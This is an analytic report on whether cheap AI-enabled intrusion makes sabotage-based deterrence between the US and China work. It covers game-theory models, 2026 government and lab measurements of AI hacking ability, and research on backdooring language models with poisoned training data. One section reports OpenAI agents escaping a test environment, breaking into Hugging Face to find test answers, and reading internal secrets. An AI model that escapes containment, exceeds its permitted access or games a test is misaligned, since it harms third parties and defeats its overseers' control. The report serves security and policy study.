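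The last figure may be too low. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. If China did attack, it would probably have judged that the United States would give way, perhaps with good reason. With 80 percent for the third premise, the product would be about 34 percent. The commenter who thought mild sabotage almost certain argued similarly that a persistent campaign of cyberattacks would suggest that China could see them working. That commenter's own figures multiply to about 60 percent for a version of MAIM limited to mild sabotage. Another commenter thought even the 70 percent was much too high, because Chinese leaders would find the idea outlandish and could easily persuade themselves that their own companies were close behind.

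A more serious difficulty is that the product, 25 percent, estimates the chance that China attacks successfully and the United States then concedes, not the chance that deterrence succeeds. If the United States foresaw Chinese sabotage and never raced, China would have no need to attack. The second premise would then be false, although the threat would have worked. Delaney mentions this possibility, but he leaves it out of his calculation and gives no figure for the chance that the threat alone prevents a race. His first two premises together also imply a 42 percent chance of a six-month delay, whether or not the United States backs down.

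Cheaper intrusion would make China more likely to attempt sabotage, but it would raise Delaney's figure only if the attacks delayed American developers by at least six months. The more confident of the two commenters expects low-level sabotage to continue for a few years while both countries keep improving their AI. Under that forecast, superintelligence arrives at most a few years late, mainly because of the sabotage, since neither side has agreed to slow down.

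## Game-theory models of sabotage when intrusion is cheap

A game-theory model specifies the choices open to each state and the payoffs from every combination of choices. Modelers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no state can gain by changing its own choice alone. MAIM works only if mutual restraint is an equilibrium when sabotage is one of the choices. A model can show which assumptions lead to deterrence and which lead to sabotage without deterrence, but it cannot establish how much real governments want superintelligence or fear retaliation.

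### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

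Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and its rival gains 0. Each country then gains more by sabotaging, whether its rival does (1 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3). Both therefore choose sabotage and gain 1 each.

A game in which two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, does not yet model deterrence, because neither can make its sabotage depend on what the other does. MAIM requires a state to attack a rival that races and leave alone a rival that holds back. If a state benefits from sabotage whether or not its rival races, the threat of sabotage gives the rival no reason to hold back.

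Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable. The first is "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible, which presumably make it worse to come second and so more valuable to hinder the other side. The second is the option of a pre-emptive strike, which gives each country a reason to fear waiting. The third is repetition.

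The result for repetition is surprising. Repeating a prisoner's dilemma usually makes cooperation easier, because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in later ones. But the threat of punishment deters little if cheating now might win the whole contest, as it might in a race to superintelligence.

Root finds more hope in risks that the two countries share, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, and misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. As these risks accumulate, they could create the conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. Such cooperation would be useful, but the countries could keep dangerous AI from third parties and still sabotage each other.

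### A race without sabotage

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an earlier RAND report, models only whether countries will race and leaves out sabotage. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one will develop AGI first, and each has an even chance if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to *x*. Coming first is worth *G* more than coming second. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents catastrophes such as loss of control or war.

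A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)*G* > *c*.

If the shared loss from acceleration is larger than the expected gain, the countries are in a coordination game with two equilibria. Each country prefers to be cautious if the other is cautious, and to accelerate if the other accelerates. Mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium in this model, because once one country accelerates, both suffer the shared loss, and the other can improve its chances by accelerating too.

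To see how sabotage affects this model, take the invented values *G* = 80, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. The expected gain is 16, more than the cost of 10, so both countries race. Now suppose rivals sabotage any country that accelerates, cutting its chance from 70 to 55 percent. The gain falls to 4, less than the cost, and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. If rivals instead sabotage the country whether it accelerates or not, lowering its chance by 15 percentage points in both cases, accelerating still improves its chance by 20 points and brings a gain of 16. Sabotage that hits racers and cautious countries equally does not change the incentive to race.

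Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let *r* be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and *m* the amount by which a country earns more in the meantime from caution than from accelerating alone. If each country keeps to one policy throughout, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

((1 − *r*)/*r*) × ((0.5 − *x*)*G* − *c*) < *m*.

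With the numbers above and no sabotage, caution has to yield only about 0.7 more per round if *r* is 0.9, but 6 more if *r* is 0.5. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI is close, which is when MAIM most depends on it.

Countries can do better if they respond to each other's past behaviour. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both are cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This can sustain caution when AGI is likely to be many rounds away and mutual caution leaves both better off in the meantime than racing would. Sabotage might be a better punishment than a permanent race, since it is quicker and the punishing state can stop it. Either punishment depends on detecting cheating, so Abraham and colleagues put much weight on verification. With a grim trigger, a single false alarm would start a permanent race.

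### When restraint is rational

Several other writers think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model and prefer the stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Both want the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will cooperate will settle for a rabbit. An essay in Fortune (2026) applies this model to the United States and China. It says one benefit of cooperating is preventing mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

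*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from 2026, works out when each model applies. Two countries decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. The winner gains *W*, the loser loses the same amount, and there is a chance *q* that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both countries *D*. Nothing changes if both pause. A country that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when

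*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Above that level of risk, neither country wants to build if the other pauses. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the level is 10 percent. The harm of coming second does not affect the level, though it gives a country a strong reason to build if it expects the other to build.

In this model, sabotage deters a country from attempting a project only if the attempt itself is costly or the attack does harm beyond stopping the project. If sabotage stops the project nine times in ten and leaves the world as it was, it cuts the expected gain and the expected loss from catastrophe by the same proportion, so a project that was worth attempting before is still worth attempting.

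Katzke and Futerman reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM. The usual case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they also give rivals a reason to attack. In their view, a racing state can avoid a serious risk of war only if it can keep the project secret or if its rivals either do not understand what is at stake or expect to win the race themselves. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they think others will.

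*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that countries can verify, report and independently audit limits on frontier AI development. The second argument matters a good deal to the first because, in a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a country that is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is irrational even for a country that is certain of this. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes confidence in the other country's restraint a condition of any pact and proposes to get it from shared warning signs and enforceable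 brakes instead of trust.

A more sweeping objection to MAIM is that it has no stable equilibrium. Nuclear retaliation is almost certain and would destroy the attacker, whereas sabotage may fail and only delays a project. The benefits of superintelligence might also be unlimited, so that an aggressive attempt to build it always beats restraint. Any game with finitely many players and choices and finite payoffs has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random, so the objection has to be that restraint is not an equilibrium. That conclusion relies on the benefits being infinite. A state that expected infinite benefits would accept any risk for any chance of gaining them, so nuclear retaliation would not deter it either. If the benefits are large but finite, whether restraint is an equilibrium depends on their size, on how often sabotage works, and on what happens to a state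 that holds back.

### When to use a cyber weapon that may not last

A state that threatens to attack if its rival crosses a red line must also wait for the rival to cross it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies how long a state should wait when a defender might close the way in. The paper defines a resource as a way of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers, and gives it two properties. Stealth is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the state uses it now, and persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if the state doesn't use it.

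The state knows how much is at stake this year but not what will be at stake later. If it acts, it gains this year's stakes and may be able to use the resource again. If it waits, it keeps a better chance of having the resource in a more important year. With future gains discounted by a tenth each year, it should act when

stakes ≥ 0.9 × (persistence − stealth) × value of the resource.

The value of the resource is what the state can expect to gain from it over time if it always chooses well.

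In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, and stealth is half of persistence. If the resource is certain to last until it is used (a persistence of 1), the state should wait for a roll of 4 or higher. At a persistence of 0.8 it should act on a 3 or higher, and at 0.5 on a 2 or higher. At 0.4 or below, it should act immediately, whatever the stakes.

Patching software flaws faster lowers persistence. An attacker that could once have saved its access for a serious crisis must expect the flaw to be gone by then, so it may as well use the access in a minor dispute. More searching for flaws has the same effect, because someone else may find the flaw and tell the target. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that a growing market in unknown flaws would make attacks happen sooner. In their data, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two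 web browsers over three years, which put persistence close to 1. AI that searches for flaws quickly could lower persistence considerably.

Better detection of attacks, by contrast, gives the attacker more reason to save its resource, because lower stealth makes the attacker more likely to lose the resource by using it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, a state whose stealth is also 0.8 should act at any stakes, but one whose stealth is 0.4 should wait until the stakes reach 3. Improving patching and detection together therefore has opposing effects on the attacker's patience. In the first set of figures, stealth fell in proportion to persistence, and the attacker still became less patient.

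The stakes in MAIM are more uneven than the roll of a die, since most years would bring small disputes and one might bring an intelligence recursion. This favours patience. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the formula implies that a state with perfect persistence should wait for stakes of at least 16. If persistence drops to 0.5 and stealth is again half of persistence, the state should act once the stakes reach 4. So even when the most important events matter far more than the rest, a state that expects to lose its access has reason to attack long before its rival crosses a red line.

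Faster patching may lead states to attack sooner, but it also removes weapons, so attacks may succeed less often and sabotage will not necessarily increase. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, "using" a resource includes spying with it, so a state in a hurry might steal information instead of breaking anything. The target in the model does not respond. Axelrod and Iliev left for future work a version in which two sides attack and deter each other.

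Governments do not always follow such advice. In 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. China supplied 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this leverage for a more important dispute, because it would have lasted for years and using it was certain to weaken it.

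### A worked example

The following illustrative game, with invented numbers, includes both the red line and the resources that sabotage requires. A leading state decides whether to race for superintelligence. A rival sees that decision, then chooses whether to sabotage the leading state.

For the leader, success is worth 100, and a race succeeds unless sabotage stops it. Racing costs 10, because data centres used for the race cannot serve ordinary customers. An attack costs the leader 5 in disruption and repairs whether or not it achieves its aim, and it achieves its aim nine times in ten. Holding back in peace counts as 0. If the leader races and expects sabotage, its payoff is

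0.1 × 100 − 10 − 5 = −5.

That is worse than 0, so the leader holds back, provided that the rival then leaves it alone.

The rival loses 100 if the leader's race succeeds. Sabotage works with probability 0.9, so an attempt cuts the expected loss from 100 to 10 and is worth 90. The rival also gains 5 by slowing a leader that is holding back, because the two still compete in ordinary AI, so an attempt in that case is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The rival compares these benefits with everything it expects to lose by attacking, through retaliation, escalation and the resources spent on breaking in.

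| Rival's expected cost of an attack | Whom it sabotages | Leader's payoff from racing | Leader's payoff from holding back | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Nobody | 90 | 0 | Races |
| Between 4.5 and 90 | Only a leader that races | −5 | 0 | Holds back |
| Below 4.5 | The leader in either case | −5 | −14 | Races |

When attacks are very expensive, the threat of sabotage is not credible. As they become cheaper, the rival becomes willing to carry it out, and deterrence works. When they become cheaper still, the rival attacks even a leader that holds back from racing. That leader loses 5 to disruption and has a nine-in-ten chance of losing the ordinary business, worth 10, that it kept by not racing, so its expected payoff is −14. Racing, at −5, is now the better choice, although sabotage works just as often as before.

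More effective sabotage would not restore deterrence. If the rival attacks whether a state races or holds back, the advantage of racing is the chance that sabotage fails times the difference between the prize and the cost of racing, here 0.1 × 90 = 9. If sabotage worked 99% of the time, racing would still be better by 0.9.

The rival loses as well. Suppose an attack lowers its payoff by 2. By attacking a restrained leader, it hopes to gain 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The leader foresees this and races, so the rival has an expected loss of 10 from the race plus 2 from its sabotage. If it could have convincingly promised to leave a restrained leader alone, it would have lost nothing. When sabotage is cheap, the two states reach an outcome much like Root's, in which they harm each other although both would prefer peace.

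### Keeping the promise not to attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why a deterrent threat needs a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. A threat to shoot someone who takes another step deters only if that person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. In MAIM, cheap intrusion makes the threat of sabotage more believable and the promise to hold back less so. Mazarr proposes an alternative to threats of preventive war that includes assurance, mutual restraint and resilience.

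The promise can work even if the leader does not fully believe it. If the leader in the example thinks there is a chance *a* that its rival will sabotage it when it holds back, restraint is worth −14*a*, and it holds back as long as *a* is below 5/14, or about 36 percent. This threshold is the same whether the rival attacks out of opportunism or because it has mistaken ordinary research for a race. The risk of an attack also grows with the number of rivals. If three rivals would each attack independently with a chance of 15 percent, the chance of at least one attack is about 39 percent, which is above the threshold. Cheap intrusion could therefore also undermine MAIM by increasing the number of states whose promises the leader has to believe.

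Deterrence also depends heavily on how far the rival's full cost of sabotage falls. With these numbers, it works when that cost is anywhere between 4.5 and 90, and breaking in is only part of the cost. Even if intrusion were free, a 5 percent chance of retaliation that did damage worth 100 would raise the expected cost to 5, enough to protect a restrained leader. A leader that can identify saboteurs and punish unprovoked attacks therefore makes its rivals' promises not to attack more credible. Attacks that it cannot trace, or mistakes for ordinary technical failures, do the most harm to assurance.

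A rival may also leave a restrained leader alone to save its access for later. Suppose the rival has only one way in, using it now would reveal it, and there is a one in ten chance that the leader will race in future. Sabotage today is worth 4.5, but it gives up the chance to stop that later race, which has an expected value of 0.1 × 90 = 9. The rival has little reason to save its access if the leader is likely to close it before then anyway (low persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms), or if the rival can cheaply find another way in. Faster patching and cheaper intrusion would therefore both weaken the leader's assurance that it will be left alone if it shows restraint.

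The result depends heavily on some of the assumptions. One is that racing and suffering an attack together reduce the leader's payoff by 15. Without those losses, racing under sabotage would be worth 10, and nothing in the example would deter it. With them, sabotage has to succeed more than 85% of the time to deter racing, and even at the example's success rate, deterrence fails if the prize is worth more than 150. Whether sabotage of a real AI project could succeed that often is an engineering question that the game can't answer.

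Deterrence fails in the last row only because a restrained state still has an AI business to lose, while a racing state has already given its up. If a restrained leader lost only the 5 from disruption when sabotaged, its payoff would be −5 whether it raced or held back, and it would have no preference. A rival that interfered only mildly might therefore damage assurance much less than one that tried to cripple the leader's whole industry.

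The example also assumes the game is played only once. The theory of repeated games suggests that in a long relationship, the rival could give up its gain of 2.5 each year to preserve a peace worth more. But the leader would have to check that the rival was keeping its promise, which is difficult when sabotage is covert. The leader may suspect an attack that never happened when a training run goes badly, and even after a good run it cannot be sure that nobody has tampered with the model.

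## Measurements of how far AI has cheapened intrusion

Breaking in is one of a saboteur's costs, and in 2026 several organisations measured how far AI has reduced it. AI models can now find and exploit flaws for a few hundred dollars, even in a fairly well-protected network, if nobody is there to respond. None of the tests examined whether an intruder could keep hidden access to a rival state's best-guarded AI project until a crisis, which is closer to what MAIM requires.

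### Single tasks and undefended networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release, succeeded on them 73 percent of the time.

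A real attack strings many such steps together, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts, and the next best model averaged 16.

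The other early range matters more for sabotage because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first, getting stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network, so AISI learned little about the model's skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6.

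Neither network had active defenders. The models started with access to the networks and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly.

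*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the first two ranges, also found that models got further when they could use more computing power during an attack. Each time that computing power was multiplied by the same factor, progress increased by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A government could spend far more on one important target than AISI spends on a test.

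### A hardened network for a few hundred dollars

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range has much stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models took control in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took control.

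*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attacks took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower price, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000.

The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one important Windows defence for technical reasons, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users. Some of these conditions made the attack easier, but AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results.

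AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. A foreign government would have to get around those safeguards if it used the public version, but not if it had built or stolen a model.

Cost was seldom the main obstacle to an attack by a great power, as Slayton's study of Stuxnet illustrates. Cheaper attacks probably matter more because they let a state make many more attempts, and because they let states that could never have afforded a large force of skilled hackers make attempts too.

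### OpenAI's "critical" threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

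Three weeks later, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

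The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in products including a widely used database and a common browser, but it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

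The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's examples were products built to resist attack, and Irregular kept its strongest term for targets that Astra could not defeat. Both sets of results are consistent with a model that can break a lot of well-made software but not the best-protected systems. The results also concern products more than organisations, so they give little evidence about what happens when a security team is actively defending against the attack.

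### How widely the ability has spread

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (2026) describes AISI tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on narrow cyber tasks and about seven months on ranges, though AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. These ranges also lacked active defenders. In 2025, AISI had put the lag at 6 to 10 months.

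The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit its hacking ability. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but the previous model had scored only 33 percent. General progress therefore raised the score several times more than the restriction lowered it. These are benchmark scores and don't measure how well the model would attack a defended organisation.

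Criminals and other attackers already use such tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed partly to cheap and capable open models. It added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, these attacks seem to have done the most harm to organisations that neglect basic security.

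The spread of these tools makes assurance harder, because it adds to the number of states whose promises a restrained leader has to believe.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the agents escaped from their test environment and looked for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers. They got in on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

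The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI and found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it publishes.

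The breach shows that AI agents can enter an AI company's working systems without a government behind them. But Hugging Face exists to share models and data with the public, and is not a secret project protected by a state. What happened at OpenAI may be more relevant. Axios reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, says that OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its agents had done. But those agents were already running on OpenAI's own computers, so their position was closer to a disloyal employee's than to a foreign hacker's.

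Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. A state that had sabotaged a rival's project would have no such reason to admit it, and the victim might not know the attacker was a state.

### Spying and copying

Public evidence about state espionage against AI developers is thin, as we would expect if spies were successfully avoiding detection. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers reports of a theft from OpenAI. These reports are evidence that outsiders have stolen from a leading developer, but not that a state was behind the theft.

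A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A paying customer can collect these outputs by asking questions. In September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who considered it one of several factors.

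Distillation, like stealing model weights, is an alternative to sabotage because it narrows the gap, but it works only if the rival can use the stronger model. In an intelligence recursion, the developer would use its most important models inside the laboratory and would not have to sell access to them. Distillation may therefore reduce the temptation to sabotage in the years before a recursion but help little once one begins. A rival would then have to steal the model or stop the project.

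### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same models to search for flaws, and some got access first. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing in April to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview on their own software before other companies developed equally capable models. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply much of the computing that AI developers depend on.

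By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Foreign intelligence services cannot exploit a flaw that a developer removes before releasing the software.

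Repairs were slower elsewhere. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had so far fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but several maintainers, often volunteers, said they had more work than they could handle. Some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the update.

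Software makers have since begun fixing flaws faster. The head of the NCSC said in a November speech that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

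David Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more for now. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. One reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI tool makes a mistake, while a defender whose tool installs a faulty update may shut down its own business.

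### Laboratory code and the power supply

The case for MAIM relies on an attacker's advantage that may not apply to AI laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue, in a discussion of terrorism, that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure favour the attacker because operators are slow to patch old systems. They grant that frequently updated software fares better. The AI projects that MAIM concerns combine both kinds of system.

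A laboratory's own code is closer to the second kind, because its engineers change it constantly and can repair a flaw without waiting for an outside supplier or a volunteer. Anthropic provides some evidence that this speeds up repairs. In three weeks, companies used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they owned, which was much faster than the open-source repairs. A leading AI developer can also search its systems with a new model before anyone outside has it. AISI tried something similar on a test copy of its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff used a number of leading models to find and fix several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

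Still, a laboratory that can patch quickly may not be secure. It relies on much open-source software that other people maintain, and the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read suggest that good programmers can leave valuable credentials exposed. Frequent updates make it harder for an intruder to rely on any one weakness, but new code also brings new flaws.

The power supply is a much better example of slowly patched infrastructure. Operators of power stations and grids often run equipment for decades and cannot easily switch it off for an update. A recent exercise by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggests that some of them would also struggle to notice an attack. CISA staff posing as hackers gained high-level control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One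 Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one organisation's security team caught the initial intrusion. In *Cyber chief*, a news release from November, Britain's NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and says that "tech on the cheap" has left old weaknesses exposed.

Cooling is harder to classify. A data centre built last year has new cooling equipment, and its owner can choose the supplier and isolate the controls from other networks. But the equipment may run industrial software that the owner rarely updates, because interrupting the cooling could overheat chips worth billions of dollars.

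The slow-patching argument therefore supports the threat of attacking power supplies better than the threat of covert sabotage, a milder step on the escalation ladder. Covert sabotage means tampering with training code, data or model weights, which sit mostly in the systems that a laboratory can update fastest. The systems that supply electricity are older and more vulnerable, but an attack on them would be obvious at once, might cut off power to civilians, and would be closer to what a government regards as an act of war. Damaging physical equipment also takes more than intrusion. If intrusion stays cheap longest in the power grid, it does less to provide the mild, deniable option that makes MAIM's threat credible.

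### Access that has to last

A state that wants to hold sabotage in reserve has to break into its rival's systems before a crisis and keep its access until the crisis comes. The tests measure only the break-in. A model passes Zero Energy when it gains control of the research systems, and it does not have to keep its access for six months while engineers replace machines, change passwords and look for intruders.

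In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had a 59 percent success rate on long attack scenarios, up from 27 percent for its predecessor. On short tests of evading detection, it scored 52 percent and its predecessor scored 51. One set of short tests is limited evidence, but it suggests that models may get better at breaking in without getting better at avoiding detection.

Real organisations have had mixed success in detecting and expelling intruders. Hugging Face expelled its intruders in two days, OpenAI took more than a week to notice, and one of the organisations that CISA tested noticed nothing. A superpower's most secret AI project would presumably be better protected than any of them, with help from its intelligence services. But its attackers would also have more resources than the models in the tests, including human experts, recruited insiders and years to prepare.

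Faster repair lowers what Axelrod and Iliev call persistence, which adds to the pressure to use access early. But an attacker with good AI can look for a new way in when it loses the old one. If it could always find one within days, losing access would matter little. Zero Energy provides some evidence for this, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day to find one.

A more informative test would run a model for several months against a network with a working security team and regular updates, and check on randomly chosen days whether the model still had control. If it usually did, a government would have much better grounds for believing it could wait for a rival to cross a red line before acting. A model that often got in but soon lost access would be more useful for theft and harassment than for a threat that has to hold for years.

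## Technical evidence on how long sabotage would delay an AI project

An intruder who keeps access until a crisis still has to cause a lasting delay, for which Delaney's estimate uses a threshold of six months. AI developers have published a lot about how their training runs break down and how quickly they recover, because chips, cables and software often fail without an attack. These records show what a saboteur would have to overcome. But engineers built their defences against accidents, and an intelligent opponent can look for damage that those defences miss.

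### Training data

Developers train large models mostly on text from the public web, so a saboteur may be able to tamper with the training data without breaking in anywhere. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tampering is enough. The team, mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

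The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a specific trigger. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. When the team gave existing models a short period of extra training, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

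This matters less for delay than it may seem, because the experiment did not try to reduce the models' general ability. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, as intended, and in the extra-training experiments their scores on standard tests hardly changed. To make a rival's model worse at AI research, a saboteur would need to cause a general loss of ability, which would probably take far more poisoned text and show up in the developer's routine measurements. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

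Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they rarely include its trigger. Engineers who suspect one can search the training data for poisoned examples, train the model further on clean text, or restart training, which takes longest. If the poisoned examples are spread through all the data, every saved copy of the model except the earliest may be affected, and the delay is as long as the training run itself.

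### Weights and the training process

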